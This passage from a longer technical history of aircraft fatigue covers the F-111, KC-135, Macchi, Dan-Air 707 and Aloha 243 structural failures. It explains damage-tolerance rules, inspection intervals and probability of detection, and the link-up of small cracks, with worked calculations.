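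General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, wanted to know "what we bought in terms of service life" in each type of aircraft. In November 1958 the Air Force formally set up its Aircraft Structural Integrity Program to find out. Manufacturers had to test a whole airframe under the loads they expected in service. The Air Force then divided the hours to failure by a scatter factor, usually four, to estimate service life. John Lincoln, an Air Force engineer, explains this method in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000).

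### A wing lost after 107 hours

The F-111 was a fighter-bomber whose wings swung back for supersonic flight, so each wing passed its whole load into the fuselage through a pivot. Designers used a very strong steel called D6ac for the pivot fittings and the box that joined them across the fuselage.

General Dynamics, the manufacturer, began fatigue testing in August 1968. The box failed at a bolt after a few hundred hours, and again at a bracket hole in February 1969. A modified test article failed in June at 8,000 hours. After another modification, a new box reached 16,000 hours. The test loads were more severe than those the Air Force expected in service, so it accepted the result as proof of a 6,000-hour life with a scatter factor of four.

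On 22 December 1969 an F-111A was pulling up from a rocket-firing pass at the Nellis range in Nevada when its left wing came off, killing both crew members. The aircraft had flown for 107 hours. The load was about 3.5 g, or three and a half times the force in level flight, and less than half of what the designers had allowed for.

The wing had failed at the lower plate of its pivot fitting, where investigators found a 23.4 by 5.9 mm flaw. The steel at the flaw's surface had lost carbon, and the fracture face had iron oxide on it. Both are signs of the high temperatures used in forging and heat treatment, so the flaw must have been there before the aircraft flew. Lincoln describes it as a crack that formed as the forging cooled, while AFGROW calls it a forging lap, a fold in the metal. A fatigue crack had grown only a short way from the flaw before the plate broke.

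### Why neither the test nor the factory found it

A fatigue test on a sound part measures how long a crack takes to form and then grow until the part breaks. The fitting on the crashed aircraft was already cracked when it left the factory, so most of this process was already complete.

A larger scatter factor would not have helped. Lincoln notes that the lives of high-strength steel parts vary so much that the factor may need to be as high as 13, instead of the 4 that the Air Force used. The F-111 test represented about 24,000 hours of service, so a factor of 13 would have given a life of about 1,850 hours, still 17 times as long as the crashed aircraft lasted. Covering this aircraft would have taken a factor of more than 200, which would have limited the whole fleet to about 100 hours per aircraft.

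Testing more airframes would not have been practical either. General Dynamics built 563 F-111s, and the Air Force never found the same kind of flaw in another one. Engineers testing one at random would have had a 1 in 563 chance of picking the flawed aircraft.

That left inspection. The factory had used three methods on the fitting, and all three missed the flaw:

- In magnetic particle inspection, a worker magnetises the part and iron particles gather at any crack. The fitting was so large and awkwardly shaped that the magnetic field was too weak to move the particles to the flaw.
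- In ultrasonic inspection, a worker sends sound pulses into the metal and looks for echoes. The method could not detect a flaw lying at this angle to the surface.
- X-rays probably failed because the flaw was tightly closed and also lay at a bad angle.

AFGROW adds that the flaw was close to a reinforcing rib, which helped to hide it.

### Breaking the weak aircraft on the ground

The Air Force grounded the fleet and had to find out which of the other aircraft were safe. A member of its advisory panel, C. Tiffany, had screened steel fuel tanks for the space programme by loading them while they were very cold. Cold makes steel less tough, so a smaller crack can break it. An aircraft that survives a heavy load in the cold can therefore contain only small cracks, and engineers can calculate how long these would take to become dangerous at normal temperatures.

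Engineers can calculate the largest crack that would survive the test by putting the test stress and the metal's toughness at the test temperature into the formula for the critical length. In the worked example from the first section, any crack shorter than about 22 mm would survive a test at one and a third times the normal peak stress with no loss of toughness, as in the Comet's pressure checks. The plate might then break after another 6,000 cycles. If engineers instead doubled the stress, and the cold reduced the toughness by 30%, only cracks shorter than about 4.8 mm would survive, and these would need at least 34,000 more cycles to break the plate. This is why the F-111 test could give much more assurance than the Comet's pressure checks.

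Engineers cooled each F-111 to −40°C and loaded it to its design limits of 7.33 g upwards and 2.4 g downwards. They had tested 340 aircraft by February 1972, and they repeated the test after about 1,500 flight hours.

By 2000 there had been 11 major failures in these tests. According to Lincoln, all of those aircraft would have failed in flight sooner than the fatigue test had indicated. The 1969 flaw may have been unique, but other F-111s were also at risk of failing early. Mills, Clark and colleagues (2001), in *Review of F-111 Structural Materials*, blame the early failures on manufacturing defects and on steel whose toughness varied widely and was sometimes unacceptably low. They report that there were no more structural failures in flight after the recovery programme.

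### The 1974 rule

Lincoln thinks the Air Force would probably have treated the F-111 flaw as an isolated case if the rest of its fleet had been sound. But the KC-135 tanker and the wing boxes of the C-5A, a large transport, were also cracking early. A KC-135 wing had lasted 55,080 hours in a 1962 fatigue test, yet fourteen KC-135s in service had fast-running cracks in their lower wing skins between 1,800 and 5,000 hours.

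About every 200 flights, the tanker test included a load of 90% of the design limit. Such high loads slow the growth of cracks, a problem that had also affected the Comet tests. When the Air Force repeated the tanker test in 1972 with a more realistic 62%, it found 1,060 cracks instead of 367, and they appeared earlier. The wing still lasted almost exactly as long, 55,505 hours, so the cracks gave earlier warning of its failure.

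In July 1974 the Air Force issued MIL-A-83444, which required the structure of new military aircraft to be damage tolerant. The specification covers any part whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, except landing gear and advanced composites. Wood and Engle (1979) reproduce it and explain the reasoning behind it in *USAF Damage Tolerant Design Handbook*.

Designers had to assume that every such part left the factory with a flaw in the worst place and at the worst angle to the stress, and then calculate how that flaw would grow under service loads. They had to assume a larger flaw where safety depended only on slow crack growth, as in a part with no backup, than in a fail-safe structure.

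| Position of flaw in a thick part | New, slow crack growth | New, fail-safe | After inspection in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of a hole | 1.27 mm | 0.51 mm | 6.35 mm beyond the fastener head |
| Surface, away from holes | 3.18 mm deep, 6.35 mm long | 1.27 mm deep, 2.54 mm long | 6.35 mm deep, 12.7 mm long |

The sizes in the last column are larger because inspectors in service usually work on an assembled aircraft with the fasteners still in place. If inspectors could check the part only by eye, designers had to assume they could miss a crack with 51 mm showing. Designers also had to assume a 0.13 mm corner flaw at every hole, to represent ordinary imperfect drilling.

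These flaws stand in for the burrs, scratches, badly drilled holes and weld defects that a real part may have. The US Air Force's *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Operational Life Limits* (2011) describes modeling them all as virtually impossible. The Air Force chose flaw sizes that inspectors could be expected to find, reasoning that a part with a larger flaw would not leave the factory.

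The F-111 flaw was larger in both dimensions than the surface flaw in the table, so a designer who followed the 1974 rule would not have allowed for it. The rule would have protected that aircraft only by requiring manufacturers to inspect every critical region of every part, and only if those inspections worked better than the ones in the 1960s.

If inspectors could check a part in service, the assumed crack had to take at least two inspection intervals to become critical. The Air Force expected major inspections about four times in an aircraft's design life. Parts that nobody could inspect were allowed if the factory flaw would take at least two design lifetimes to become critical.

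Civil authorities do not accept this option. They treat a part that cannot be inspected as a safe-life part, with a retirement age that may be too short to be economic. Their caution seems justified, because if the flaw is larger than assumed, no inspection will catch it. If the plate in the worked example started with a 1.27 mm crack, it would last about 83,000 cycles, so the Air Force would allow a design life of about 41,000 cycles without inspection. If the crack actually started at 6 mm, the plate would break at about 28,000 cycles.

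The 1974 rule also unintentionally gave manufacturers little reason to take on the extra work of qualifying a design as fail-safe, because it required crack growth calculations for fail-safe structures too. The US Air Force's *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Fail-Safety Life Limits* (2011) acknowledges that no aircraft was ever designed and certified to the rule's fail-safe requirements. The Air Force now prefers fail-safe design, because backup structure also protects against corrosion, accidental damage and maintenance mistakes.

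### Calculating the interval

To set an inspection interval, engineers need to know the smallest crack that inspectors can reliably find, the critical length, and how fast the crack grows from one to the other. The Paris law gives the growth rate for metal. Scheduling inspections for something other than metal would require substitutes for all three.

In the worked example, the critical length is 39 mm. If inspectors can find the crack at 10 mm, the remaining life is

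3,592 × (1/√0.010 − 1/√0.039) ≈ 17,700 cycles

The inspection interval is half of this, about 8,900 cycles, or four years at six flights a day. If a better method can find the crack at 2 mm, about 62,000 cycles remain, and the interval rises to 31,000 cycles, or about 14 years. Finding cracks at a fifth of the length therefore makes the interval three and a half times as long.

Setting the inspection interval to half the remaining life guarantees two inspections while the crack is long enough to find. With the 10 mm method, the crack is between 10 and about 18 mm long at the earlier inspection, and between 18 and 39 mm at the later one. The two inspections give inspectors a second chance if they miss the crack, or some margin if it grows faster than expected.

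It may not be enough for both. Suppose the plate carries 20% more stress than the engineers assumed. The critical length falls to 27 mm, and a crack grows from 10 mm to failure in about 8,200 cycles. This is shorter than the inspection interval of 8,900 cycles, so a crack could reach 10 mm and break the plate between inspections. With the 2 mm method, a crack takes about 34,000 cycles to become critical at the higher stress, so an interval of 31,000 still provides at least one inspection.

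Lincoln describes a mistake of this kind with the T-38, a jet trainer. The Air Force's training command changed how it flew the aircraft without telling the engineers who set the inspection intervals, so they left the intervals unchanged, and a failure followed.

The timing of the first inspection also matters. With the 10 mm method, a crack that starts at 1 mm becomes detectable only after about 78,000 cycles. If inspectors checked the plate every 8,900 cycles from new, they would find nothing in the first eight inspections and could detect the crack only at the ninth and tenth.

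### What a 90% chance of detection means

Inspectors sometimes miss large cracks and find small ones, although the calculation so far has treated each crack as either findable or not. Engineers describe this with the probability of detection, the proportion of cracks of a given size that inspectors find with a given method under given conditions. It normally rises with crack size.

Wood and Engle explain that the 1974 flaw sizes for slow-crack-growth parts come from a standard of 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. The confidence level accounts for the limited number of cracks in a trial. Suppose inspectors examine 29 cracks of the same size and find them all. If their true detection rate were only 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%. Finding 28 out of 28 would fall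 just short of the standard. More often, as AFGROW describes, engineers test cracks of many sizes and fit a curve to show how detection changes with length.

For fail-safe parts the Air Force kept the 90% but required only 50% confidence, which allowed the smaller flaws in the table. Wood and Engle call this figure "somewhat arbitrary".

Inspection results from a laboratory may not hold in a hangar. Cherry and Knott (2022) point out in *What Is Probability of Detection?* that parts differ from their drawings, sensors and operators vary, and temperature and electrical interference affect the readings. In the 1970s, the US Air Force studied its inspectors at their bases in a programme called "Have Cracks, Will Travel". According to AFGROW, the results showed that inspection needed to become more reliable.

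Two inspections that each miss 10% of cracks will together miss 1% only if the misses are independent, meaning that a crack missed the first time is no more likely than any other to be missed the second time. Often the same cause affects both inspections. The crack may be tightly closed, under sealant, or at a bad angle.

For example, suppose that inspectors miss 2% of ordinary cracks and 82% of awkward ones, and that one crack in ten is awkward. The average miss rate is 10%:

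0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

The chance of missing the same crack twice is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 0.068

So two inspections miss almost 7% of cracks instead of 1%, and nearly all of the missed cracks are awkward ones. In general, the chance that both inspections miss a crack is m² + v, where m is the average miss rate and v is the variance in that rate across cracks. The result is 1% only if every crack is equally hard to find.

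The F-111 fitting is an extreme case because all three of the factory's inspection methods missed the same flaw. The flaw's angle hid it from two of them, and the shape of the part hid it from the third. If each method had independently missed 10% of flaws, only one flaw in a thousand would have escaped all three. Using a different method for the second inspection helps only if that method can find flaws that the first one misses.

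Crack growth, however, makes the second inspector more likely to find a crack if its small size was the only difficulty. Two inspections could then miss fewer than 1% of such cracks. But growth does not help if both inspectors follow instructions to look in the wrong place.

Inspectors may also grow complacent after many inspections that find nothing, a concern raised in the US Air Force's bulletin on operational life limits. The schedule makes this likely because serious manufacturing flaws are rare.

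That rarity also makes a fairly high miss rate tolerable. If one aircraft in a thousand has a serious flaw and inspectors miss 7% of such flaws, about 7 aircraft in 100,000 are in danger. But if every aircraft in an old fleet has a growing crack, the same miss rate leaves 7 in 100 in danger. In the early 1970s the Air Force believed that inspections could protect an aircraft indefinitely, and that rising repair costs would eventually force the aircraft's retirement. By 2011 the Air Force had concluded that it also needed to set operational limits.

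### Where engineers still retire parts by age

Safe-life design avoids these problems with inspectors because, once engineers have set the retirement age, safety does not depend on anyone finding a small crack. The method also suits parts that break when their cracks are still tiny. The US Air Force's *Nondestructive inspection team strives to increase reliability* gives the capability of a typical manual eddy current inspection, which detects cracks by their effect on electric currents in the metal, as about a tenth of an inch (2.5 mm). By the formula for the critical length, a steel part with a peak stress of 900 MPa and a toughness of 55 MPa√m would break when a crack through the middle was about 2.4 mm long from tip to tip. Such an inspection could not be relied on to find the crack before the part broke, however often it was done.

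This is one reason landing gear still has a safe life. Wanhill and colleagues list other uses of safe-life design, including most small private aircraft and some parts of helicopters and military aircraft. The US Navy still requires it. *Aircraft fatigue*, a page from Australia's defence research agency, DST, describes an engine turbine disc whose safe life the manufacturer restored to its original length after new tests.

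In the worked example, suppose that a fatigue test on the plate lasts 95,000 cycles and engineers divide this by three, retiring every plate at about 32,000. A typical plate then has a crack less than 2 mm long and two-thirds of its life left. A plate that left the factory with a 6 mm flaw still breaks before retirement, at about 28,000 cycles. With damage tolerance, inspectors who check for 10 mm cracks every 8,900 cycles have two chances to find that flaw. Sound plates can also stay in service much longer, but this requires years of inspections, most of which find nothing.

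### The Macchi wings

The Royal Australian Air Force tried both methods after the fatal Macchi MB-326H crash of 1990, in which a wing came off during a 6.5 g manoeuvre. The design was old, but the air force had replaced the wing spars in the mid-1980s. The aircraft had made 1,904 flights since then, about 70% of its safe life. That safe life came from a full-scale fatigue test in 1974 and 1975, before the new spars were made.

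The air force first looked for other badly drilled holes and planned to keep the fleet flying with regular inspections. Inspectors found cracks at manufacturing flaws in four other wings, including the right wing of the crashed aircraft. When engineers took that wing apart, they found that the inspection method could be unreliable and that cracks were also growing from holes of normal quality.

The air force therefore went back to calculating a safe life, this time from real cracks. Engineers took apart nine heavily used wings and the wings of the crashed aircraft, and measured crack growth from the marks on the fracture surfaces. They calculated a safe life that was 47% of the original, which would have cut the airworthy fleet from 69 aircraft to 11. They then examined more than 1,000 bolt holes in other spars and measured 103 cracks. This gave a figure of 52%, and the air force settled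 on 50%.

The drilling accounted for only part of the reduction. A detailed review found that the original estimate had been optimistic even for well-made wings. The estimate also made no allowance for differences in build quality, which nobody had foreseen.

Repairing the wings would have meant inspecting thousands of holes, with no guarantee of reaching every critical one. Australian Aviation reported at the time that workers could reach some cracks only by destroying the wing. The air force bought new wings instead, and 27 aircraft received them (Royal Australian Air Force, 2023). It also overhauled its system for managing airworthiness.

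Wanhill and colleagues are not surprised that inspection failed, because the Macchi's designers never intended the wing to be inspected for cracks. The air force eventually applied the shorter safe life to the fleet and also inspected some critical locations. It still did not know whether the new wings would last longer than the old ones. In October 1994 two Macchis with new wings collided in the air, and engineers who examined the damaged wings found they had been made about as well as the old ones. The air force therefore gave the new wings a similarly reduced life.

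## The Boeing 707 crash at Lusaka in 1977 and back-up structure that inspections missed

On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter belonging to the British airline Dan-Air was approaching Lusaka, Zambia, in good weather. About 25 seconds after the crew selected full landing flap, the right half of the tailplane came off. A tailplane pushes down to balance an aircraft's tendency to drop its nose, and with half of it gone the 707 dived into the ground from about 800 feet, killing all six people aboard.

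The aircraft, G-BEBP, had flown 47,621 hours and made 16,723 landings since 1963. Wanhill and colleagues give its design goals as 60,000 hours and 20 years, so it was old but still within both. It was also supposed to be fail-safe. The official British report, *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* (Wilkinson, 1979), traced the crash to a fatigue crack in the tailplane and to back-up structure that could not carry the load for long enough afterwards.

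### A new tailplane and an old test

The 707's tailplane is a hollow box with a beam, or spar, along the front and another along the rear. Each spar has strong lengthwise members called chords, joined by a thin plate called a web. According to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300, Dan-Air Services, Ltd, G-BEBP*, the rear spar normally carries about 95% of the load. Its top chord is in tension because the air pushes the tailplane down.

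The tailplane's rear spar had two chords on the 707-100, the first version of the airliner. Boeing tested that tailplane by breaking a special pin at the root of the top chord under load, and the rest of the structure held. In a separate fatigue test, the top chord cracked only after 240,000 simulated flights.

The later 707-300 had a larger tailplane, and the old back-up would have been too weak for it. Boeing added a third chord halfway up the rear spar, where bending causes almost no stress, and gave it a loose-fitting pin. This kept the chord unloaded, and so free of fatigue, until the top chord broke. Boeing relied on calculations to show that the new design was fail-safe and did no fatigue test on it, which the rules of the time allowed.

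Flight tests then showed that the new tailplane twisted too easily. Boeing thickened the bottom skin and replaced part of the aluminium top skin with stainless steel. The stiffer steel carried more load, which it passed into the top chord through a row of fasteners near the root. Boeing's engineers knew that these fasteners would carry more load, but they rechecked only the static strength. They did not realise that the steel skin would greatly shorten the fatigue life.

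Wilkinson thought it had been reasonable to expect the new chords to outlast the old ones, because they had no abrupt changes in shape like the one where the old chord had cracked. But the crack in G-BEBP started after only about 9,500 flights, one twenty-fifth of the figure from the earlier test.

### The crack at the eleventh fastener

The crack began at the edge of the eleventh fastener hole, 36 cm from the root pin. The fasteners nearer the root carried enough load to bend them and stretch their holes in the skin, which relieved the chord. The load at the eleventh was probably just too small to have this effect but large enough to start a crack. Inspectors later found a large crack at the same hole in another 707, so this was not a one-off flaw like the one in the F-111.

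The crack took about 7,200 flights to break the chord. Once it was about 7 mm long, it grew by roughly 1 mm every 125 flights, with occasional jumps, including one of 21 mm in a single flight. It did not accelerate as smoothly as the crack in the worked example, perhaps because other parts of the spar took over some of the load.

After the crash, Boeing measured the loads on an instrumented 707. The loads in flight were close to the predictions, but those on the runway were not. When pilots raised the speedbrakes (panels on top of the wing) after touchdown, the tailplane shook about five times a second. The load peaked at 80% of the highest load on a typical flight, and the original fatigue analysis had not included this shaking.

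A few seconds of shaking could add substantially to the damage. If crack growth rises with the cube of the load, as in the worked example, one swing from zero to 80% of the full load does about half as much damage as a swing to the full load. Ten such swings, or two seconds of shaking, would do about five times as much damage as one full-load swing. Even a fatigue test of the new tailplane could therefore have overstated its life if engineers had applied only the loads they knew about.

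### Why the third chord broke

Boeing's designers had expected the top chord to fail at its lug, the eye at the root through which the pin passes. They fitted thick plates there to carry the load down into the centre chord. The crack was just outboard of these plates.

The designers had treated the stump of the top chord as carrying no load after a break in that position. But the stump was very stiff, and about 30% of the bending load went back up through the web into it. This pulled the centre chord's upper flange across the grain of the metal, the direction in which it was weaker. The flange began to tear away, and the tear turned down through the centre chord. The loose pin, which was meant to preserve the back-up, contributed to the failure by making the centre chord a less stiff path for the load.

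Boeing reproduced the failure in a full-scale test, using tailplanes from retired 707s with about 20,000 landings each. The last five of its nine loadings were:

| Damage | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Root pin of rear spar's top chord removed | 67% of a design gust | No damage |
| Ten fasteners removed | Lusaka approach | No damage |
| Top chord cut where G-BEBP's had cracked | Lusaka approach | Inboard fasteners failed and upper web cracked |
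| Same, unrepaired | Approach with full up elevator | Web crack reached full depth |
| Same, unrepaired | 80% of a design gust | Both spars broke |

The first of these loadings was similar to the main case Boeing had analysed for certification, and the structure survived it. The analysis had not covered a break a short distance away.

The test spar broke at a load about 35% higher than the estimated load in a steady approach. Up elevator could have raised the load on G-BEBP above that level, and the aircraft also had small fatigue cracks in its centre chord that the test tailplane lacked. The test explains well why the back-up failed, but it gives no evidence of how long the first crack took to form, because Boeing made the cut itself.

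### What inspectors could find, and when

Wanhill and colleagues say inspections concentrated on the lugs, where designers expected cracks. Boeing recommended a broader visual inspection of the tailplane's exterior, including the rear spar, every 1,800 flying hours. It allowed 24 minutes per side for this and a few smaller tasks.

Dan-Air's schedule did not name the rear spar. The work card required inspectors to look at all visible structure, but it also listed other known trouble spots, which drew attention away from the spar. Wilkinson criticised the wording but thought it probably made no difference. After the crash, inspectors could only just see a partial crack even when they knew exactly where it was. In ordinary use, a visual check would not find one, even with a dye that seeps into cracks.

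The crack took about 3,500 flights to cross the exposed surface of the chord. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) gives the interval between routine checks as about 630 flights, so five or six checks would have fallen in that period. Dan-Air carried out the last one 176 flights before the crash, and by then the crack had been growing for about 7,000 flights.

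Once the chord had broken completely, the gap should have been wide enough to see, but the tailplane then lasted no more than about 100 flights. With checks every 630 flights, the chance that a check would fall in those 100 was about one in six.

Dan-Air's schedule called for a more thorough internal inspection, but only on a sample of a quarter of the fleet every 14,000 hours. If each round covered a different quarter, any one aircraft would get this inspection once every 56,000 hours, which is more than G-BEBP ever flew. Inspectors also had poor access to the front of the spar.

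A fail-safe design therefore needs enough time as well as enough strength. Damage must become large enough to detect, by the method inspectors actually use, while the structure has enough life left for them to find it. Wilkinson described a structure with one back-up as fail-safe only until the main part breaks. After that, its remaining life is limited, and nobody is tracking it.

The 707 was far from meeting this condition. Under the previous section's rule of two inspections before failure, visual checks that could find only a complete break would have been needed every 50 flights. A method that could find the crack as soon as it reached the exposed surface would have allowed an interval of about 1,750 flights, nearly three times the existing one.

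The FAA tightened its requirements in stages after the crash. Four days later, it required a visual inspection of the top chord. Nine days after that, it required inspection with dye or eddy currents, and in July a better eddy current method. It then required repeat inspections every 375 flights, and in 1979 it ordered airlines to add a fourth chord. Inspectors found cracks in 38 (7%) of the 521 aircraft flying with this tailplane in June 1977, and four needed new spar parts.

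Distorted fasteners had been an earlier sign of trouble. They were widespread in the fleet, and someone had replaced three on G-BEBP's left tailplane with a weaker type without recording why. But loose fasteners are common and usually harmless, and mechanics had no reason to think these mattered. Wilkinson recommended that inspection schedules identify the parts on which a fail-safe design depends, and that airlines report defects in those parts so that manufacturers could see a pattern across the fleet.

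### The civil rule of 1978

The FAA had announced a review of its fatigue rules in November 1976, six months before the Lusaka crash, so the crash sped up a change that was already under way. Tiffany and colleagues also point to the loss of an Avro 748 in Argentina in April 1976, which killed 34 people. Its wing had cracked at rivet holes under external reinforcing plates, which hid the cracks.

On 1 December 1978 the FAA issued amendment 25-45 to its rule on structural fatigue, 14 CFR 25.571. The amendment required new airliner types to be damage tolerant, as the US Air Force had required of its own aircraft since 1974. It allowed safe-life design only for parts where damage tolerance was impractical.

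The FAA published guidance that September explaining that manufacturers had to identify the parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft and the places where each was likely to crack. For each place, they had to base inspections on a crack growth calculation like the one in the previous section, including loads on the ground, and put the resulting inspection programme in the maintenance manual. Engineers choosing where to simulate a break were to consider places where it would put the most stress on neighbouring parts and places where it would be hard to detect. Boeing had not analysed the 707's top chord in this way.

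The new rule did not, however, make full-scale fatigue tests compulsory, an omission that Tiffany and colleagues criticize. The guidance still allowed a manufacturer to argue from similar structures that it had already verified. The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) finally required evidence from full-scale tests that widespread cracking would not occur within an aircraft's design life. Wanhill and colleagues note that manufacturers can no longer use tests on an older version of an aircraft to exempt a new one, a practice known as grandfathering.

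Wilkinson had made a less strict recommendation that the authority and the manufacturer review whether the original data still applied when a design had changed significantly. This would have helped only if the reviewers asked about the damaged structure, because the two 707 tailplanes were broadly similar when intact. With the top chord broken, the older rear spar carried almost no bending load, while the newer one was meant to carry most of it.

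Tiffany and colleagues also reject the conclusion, which they attribute to some FAA staff, that Lusaka justified replacing fail-safe design with inspections for small cracks. They cite the KC-135 tanker, whose wings had 28 reported cases of fast-running cracks between 1966 and 1977. In at least one, the crack reached its critical length while still hidden under a fastener head, and inspections could rarely have caught such cracks in time. None of the 28 destroyed an aircraft, and crews discovered most of them after landing because fuel was leaking from the wing. Fail-safe design worked on the tanker because the back-up structure held and the damage was obvious, a combination the 707's tailplane lacked.

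### Inspections for aircraft already flying

The 1978 amendment applied to new types, but airlines were still flying hundreds of aircraft of older types. Many were approaching or had passed their design life, according to a Federal Register notice (1997). In its *Supplemental Structural Inspection Program for Large Transport Category Airplanes* (1981), the FAA therefore asked manufacturers to reassess airliners heavier than 75,000 pounds (34 tonnes) by damage-tolerance methods, as far as practicable. Boeing already had a document for the 707, dated June 1980.

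For each critical part, the manufacturer had to list the likely sites of damage, the inspection method and the smallest damage that method could find. It also had to give the age at which inspections should begin (the inspection threshold) and the interval between them. Where inspection was impractical, the document had to set an age for replacing or modifying the part. Airlines then added the inspections to their maintenance programmes. If a manufacturer did not produce an acceptable document in time, the FAA could limit the aircraft's life or how airlines used it.

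These programmes still depended on knowing where to look. A list drawn up for the 707 before Lusaka would probably have included the lugs and left out the eleventh fastener. In its guidance, the FAA partly addressed this by telling manufacturers to revise their documents as defects were found, and by noting that some manufacturers took old aircraft apart to look for unexpected cracks.

For parts with no reported cracks, a manufacturer could set the inspection threshold from fleet experience, low enough to include many of the oldest aircraft. If inspectors found no cracks, it could raise the threshold one interval at a time until they did. This saved work on sound structure, but a clean result was reliable only if the inspection method could detect the cracks. Visual checks of the 707's top chord would have kept finding nothing while the crack grew for thousands of flights.

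## Aloha Airlines Flight 243 in 1988 and small cracks that joined

The supplemental inspections that followed the Lusaka crash did not cover the cabin skin of the Boeing 737 because Boeing had classed cracks there as "damage obvious". It expected a long crack to open a flap in the skin and let the air out safely, which the crew would almost certainly notice. On 28 April 1988, a large part of the upper cabin tore off a 737 in flight.

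Aloha Airlines Flight 243 had just levelled off at 24,000 feet on its way from Hilo to Honolulu, with 95 people aboard, when it lost about 18 feet (5.5 metres) of skin and structure behind the entrance door, according to *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its accident report. The escaping air swept a flight attendant overboard, and eight other people were seriously injured. The captain looked back and saw "blue sky where the first class ceiling had been". He landed on Maui about twelve minutes later with one engine running, because the cabin floor had bent upwards and snapped the left engine's control cables, which corrosion had already thinned.

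The aircraft, N73711, had made 89,680 flights in 19 years but had flown for only 35,496 hours, an average of less than 24 minutes per flight. Hashmi's *Revisiting Aloha Airline Flight 243*, a corrosion engineer's study of the accident, gives Boeing's design life as 51,000 hours and 75,000 flights. The aircraft had therefore used 70% of its design hours and 120% of its design flights. For the cabin, the 120% figure was somewhat lower because the shortest flights did not reach full pressure.

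After the accident, a passenger said that while boarding she had noticed a crack in the aircraft's skin along a row of rivets near the door. She had not mentioned it to the crew.

### From a weak bond to a row of cracks

The skin of a 737's cabin consists of long panels whose edges overlap by about 3 inches (76 mm). On the first 291 aircraft, including N73711, the sheets at these lap joints were 0.9 mm thick. Three rows of rivets and a layer of adhesive between the sheets held them together. Boeing meant the adhesive to carry the load from one panel to the next, which saved weight and allowed thin skin.

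The adhesive was an epoxy on a woven cloth. It cured at room temperature, so workers had to keep it on dry ice until they needed it. FAA's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711* lists three problems with this "cold bonding". Workers did not always prepare the metal well enough, moisture condensed in the joint, and some of the adhesive cured too soon. As a result, some areas bonded weakly or not at all, in a random pattern.

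Water got into the gaps and corroded the metal, which forced the joint further apart. Aloha's aircraft operated in warm, salty air. As the bond failed, the rivets took over the load.

The rivets were a poor substitute. Their heads sat flush with the skin in cone-shaped recesses, and the outer sheet was so thin that each recess went through it and left a knife edge around the hole. Cracks started at these edges along the top row of rivets, where the outer sheet carried the most load, and soon many adjacent holes had cracks.

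Wanhill and colleagues treat this as ordinary fatigue that corrosion made possible by destroying the bond. Hashmi argues that corrosion played a more direct part, with salt water eating pits into the skin and cracks growing from the pits. He cites no pits from N73711, and the fracture surfaces that investigators recovered were mostly free of corrosion. But the joint that failed first was lost at sea, so his explanation remains possible. Under either account, a test in clean, dry air would have overstated the joint's life.

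The knife edge may also matter less than it appears to. *A Laboratory Study of Multiple Site Damage in Fuselage Lap Splices* (Mayville and Sigelmann, 1993) reports more than 120 tests on joints like these. Doubling the sheet thickness, which removes the knife edge, less than doubled the joint's life. Replacing the flush rivets with larger ones whose heads sat above the skin made the joint last at least four to five times as long. This worked almost as well when the researchers deliberately left cracks extending beyond the enlarged holes, so removing the knife edge cannot fully explain the improvement.

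Nearly every arrangement of flush rivets they tried developed cracks at several holes. Higher stress shortened the life and tended to make the cracks more equal in length. This combination is dangerous because equal cracks weaken the whole row at about the same time.

### Why the skin did not open in a flap

Boeing had tested the 737's protection against long cracks by dropping guillotine blades through pressurised panels. Maclin's *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure* describes these tests and later ones by the company. The frames of a 737 are 20 inches (508 mm) apart, and reinforcing bands called tear straps run around the cabin every 10 inches. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to turn, so that a piece of skin folded outwards and released the pressure. The panels could withstand a 40-inch cut made with two blades straddling a frame.

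Boeing also had evidence from real fatigue cracks. In a full-scale test of the older 707, cracks at neighbouring rivets had joined within one bay between frames, and the skin had opened in flaps. The company's confidence was therefore reasonable, but the blades had cut sound metal, and the 707 test covered only cracks as severe as those it happened to produce.

N73711 differed in two ways. Some of the bonds between the straps and the skin had failed too, and the metal ahead of any long crack was already cracked at the rivet holes. TU Delft's *Safety Philosophies* (2018) describes the general problem that the remaining members may be unable to take over the load if they have all been deteriorating together.

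After the accident, Boeing tested lap joints with long cuts in them. A joint with sound metal around the cut held until the cut was about 40 inches long, and then opened in a flap. When engineers added small saw cuts at the neighbouring holes, a similar joint held only until the long cut reached about 20 inches, and then burst. In flat panels too, cracks shorter than 0.03 inches (0.8 mm) at every hole made a long crack significantly more dangerous.

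Maclin thought the added damage might have been unrealistically severe. In another test, Boeing took the rear fuselage of a retired 737 with 59,000 flights and pressurised it until it cracked naturally. The cracks varied in length, as they usually do, and the skin opened safely in a flap after a crack had crossed two bays. Small cracks therefore do not always stop the straps from working. The NTSB could not say whether the straps failed on Flight 243 because of cracking, because they were loose, or both.

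### How small cracks join

Engineers distinguish multiple-site damage, where the cracks are all in one element, from multiple-element damage, where they are in neighbouring ones, such as a series of frames. Either can become widespread fatigue damage, when the structure can no longer carry the load the rules require.

In a row of 4 mm holes whose centers are 25.4 mm apart, 21.4 mm of metal separates each hole from the next. If a 3 mm crack grows from each side of every hole, 15.4 mm remains uncracked, a loss of 28%, although no crack is longer than 3 mm.

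Cabin pressure puts a stress of very roughly 100 MPa in a 737's skin. The average stress in the metal left between the holes is higher, at 119 MPa without cracks and 165 MPa with them. The skin alloy begins to stretch permanently at about 310 MPa. On this simple average, the whole row would reach that stress when each crack was about 6.6 mm long.

The row can fail earlier if one crack is much longer than the others. *A brief history about multiple site damage (MSD) and current available methodologies* calls the link-up model the simplest preliminary check for this. Ahead of each crack tip is a small plastic zone, where the metal has stretched permanently. Its length is approximately

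r = (1/2π) × (K/σy)²

where K is the stress intensity from the first section and σy is the stress at which the metal yields. Two cracks join when their plastic zones touch, because none of the metal between them can then take any more load:

r₁ + r₂ ≥ L

L is the distance between the two crack tips. For a wide plate, K is σ√(πa), where a is half the crack's length, so r is (a/2)(σ/σy)². With the figures above, r is about 5% of a.

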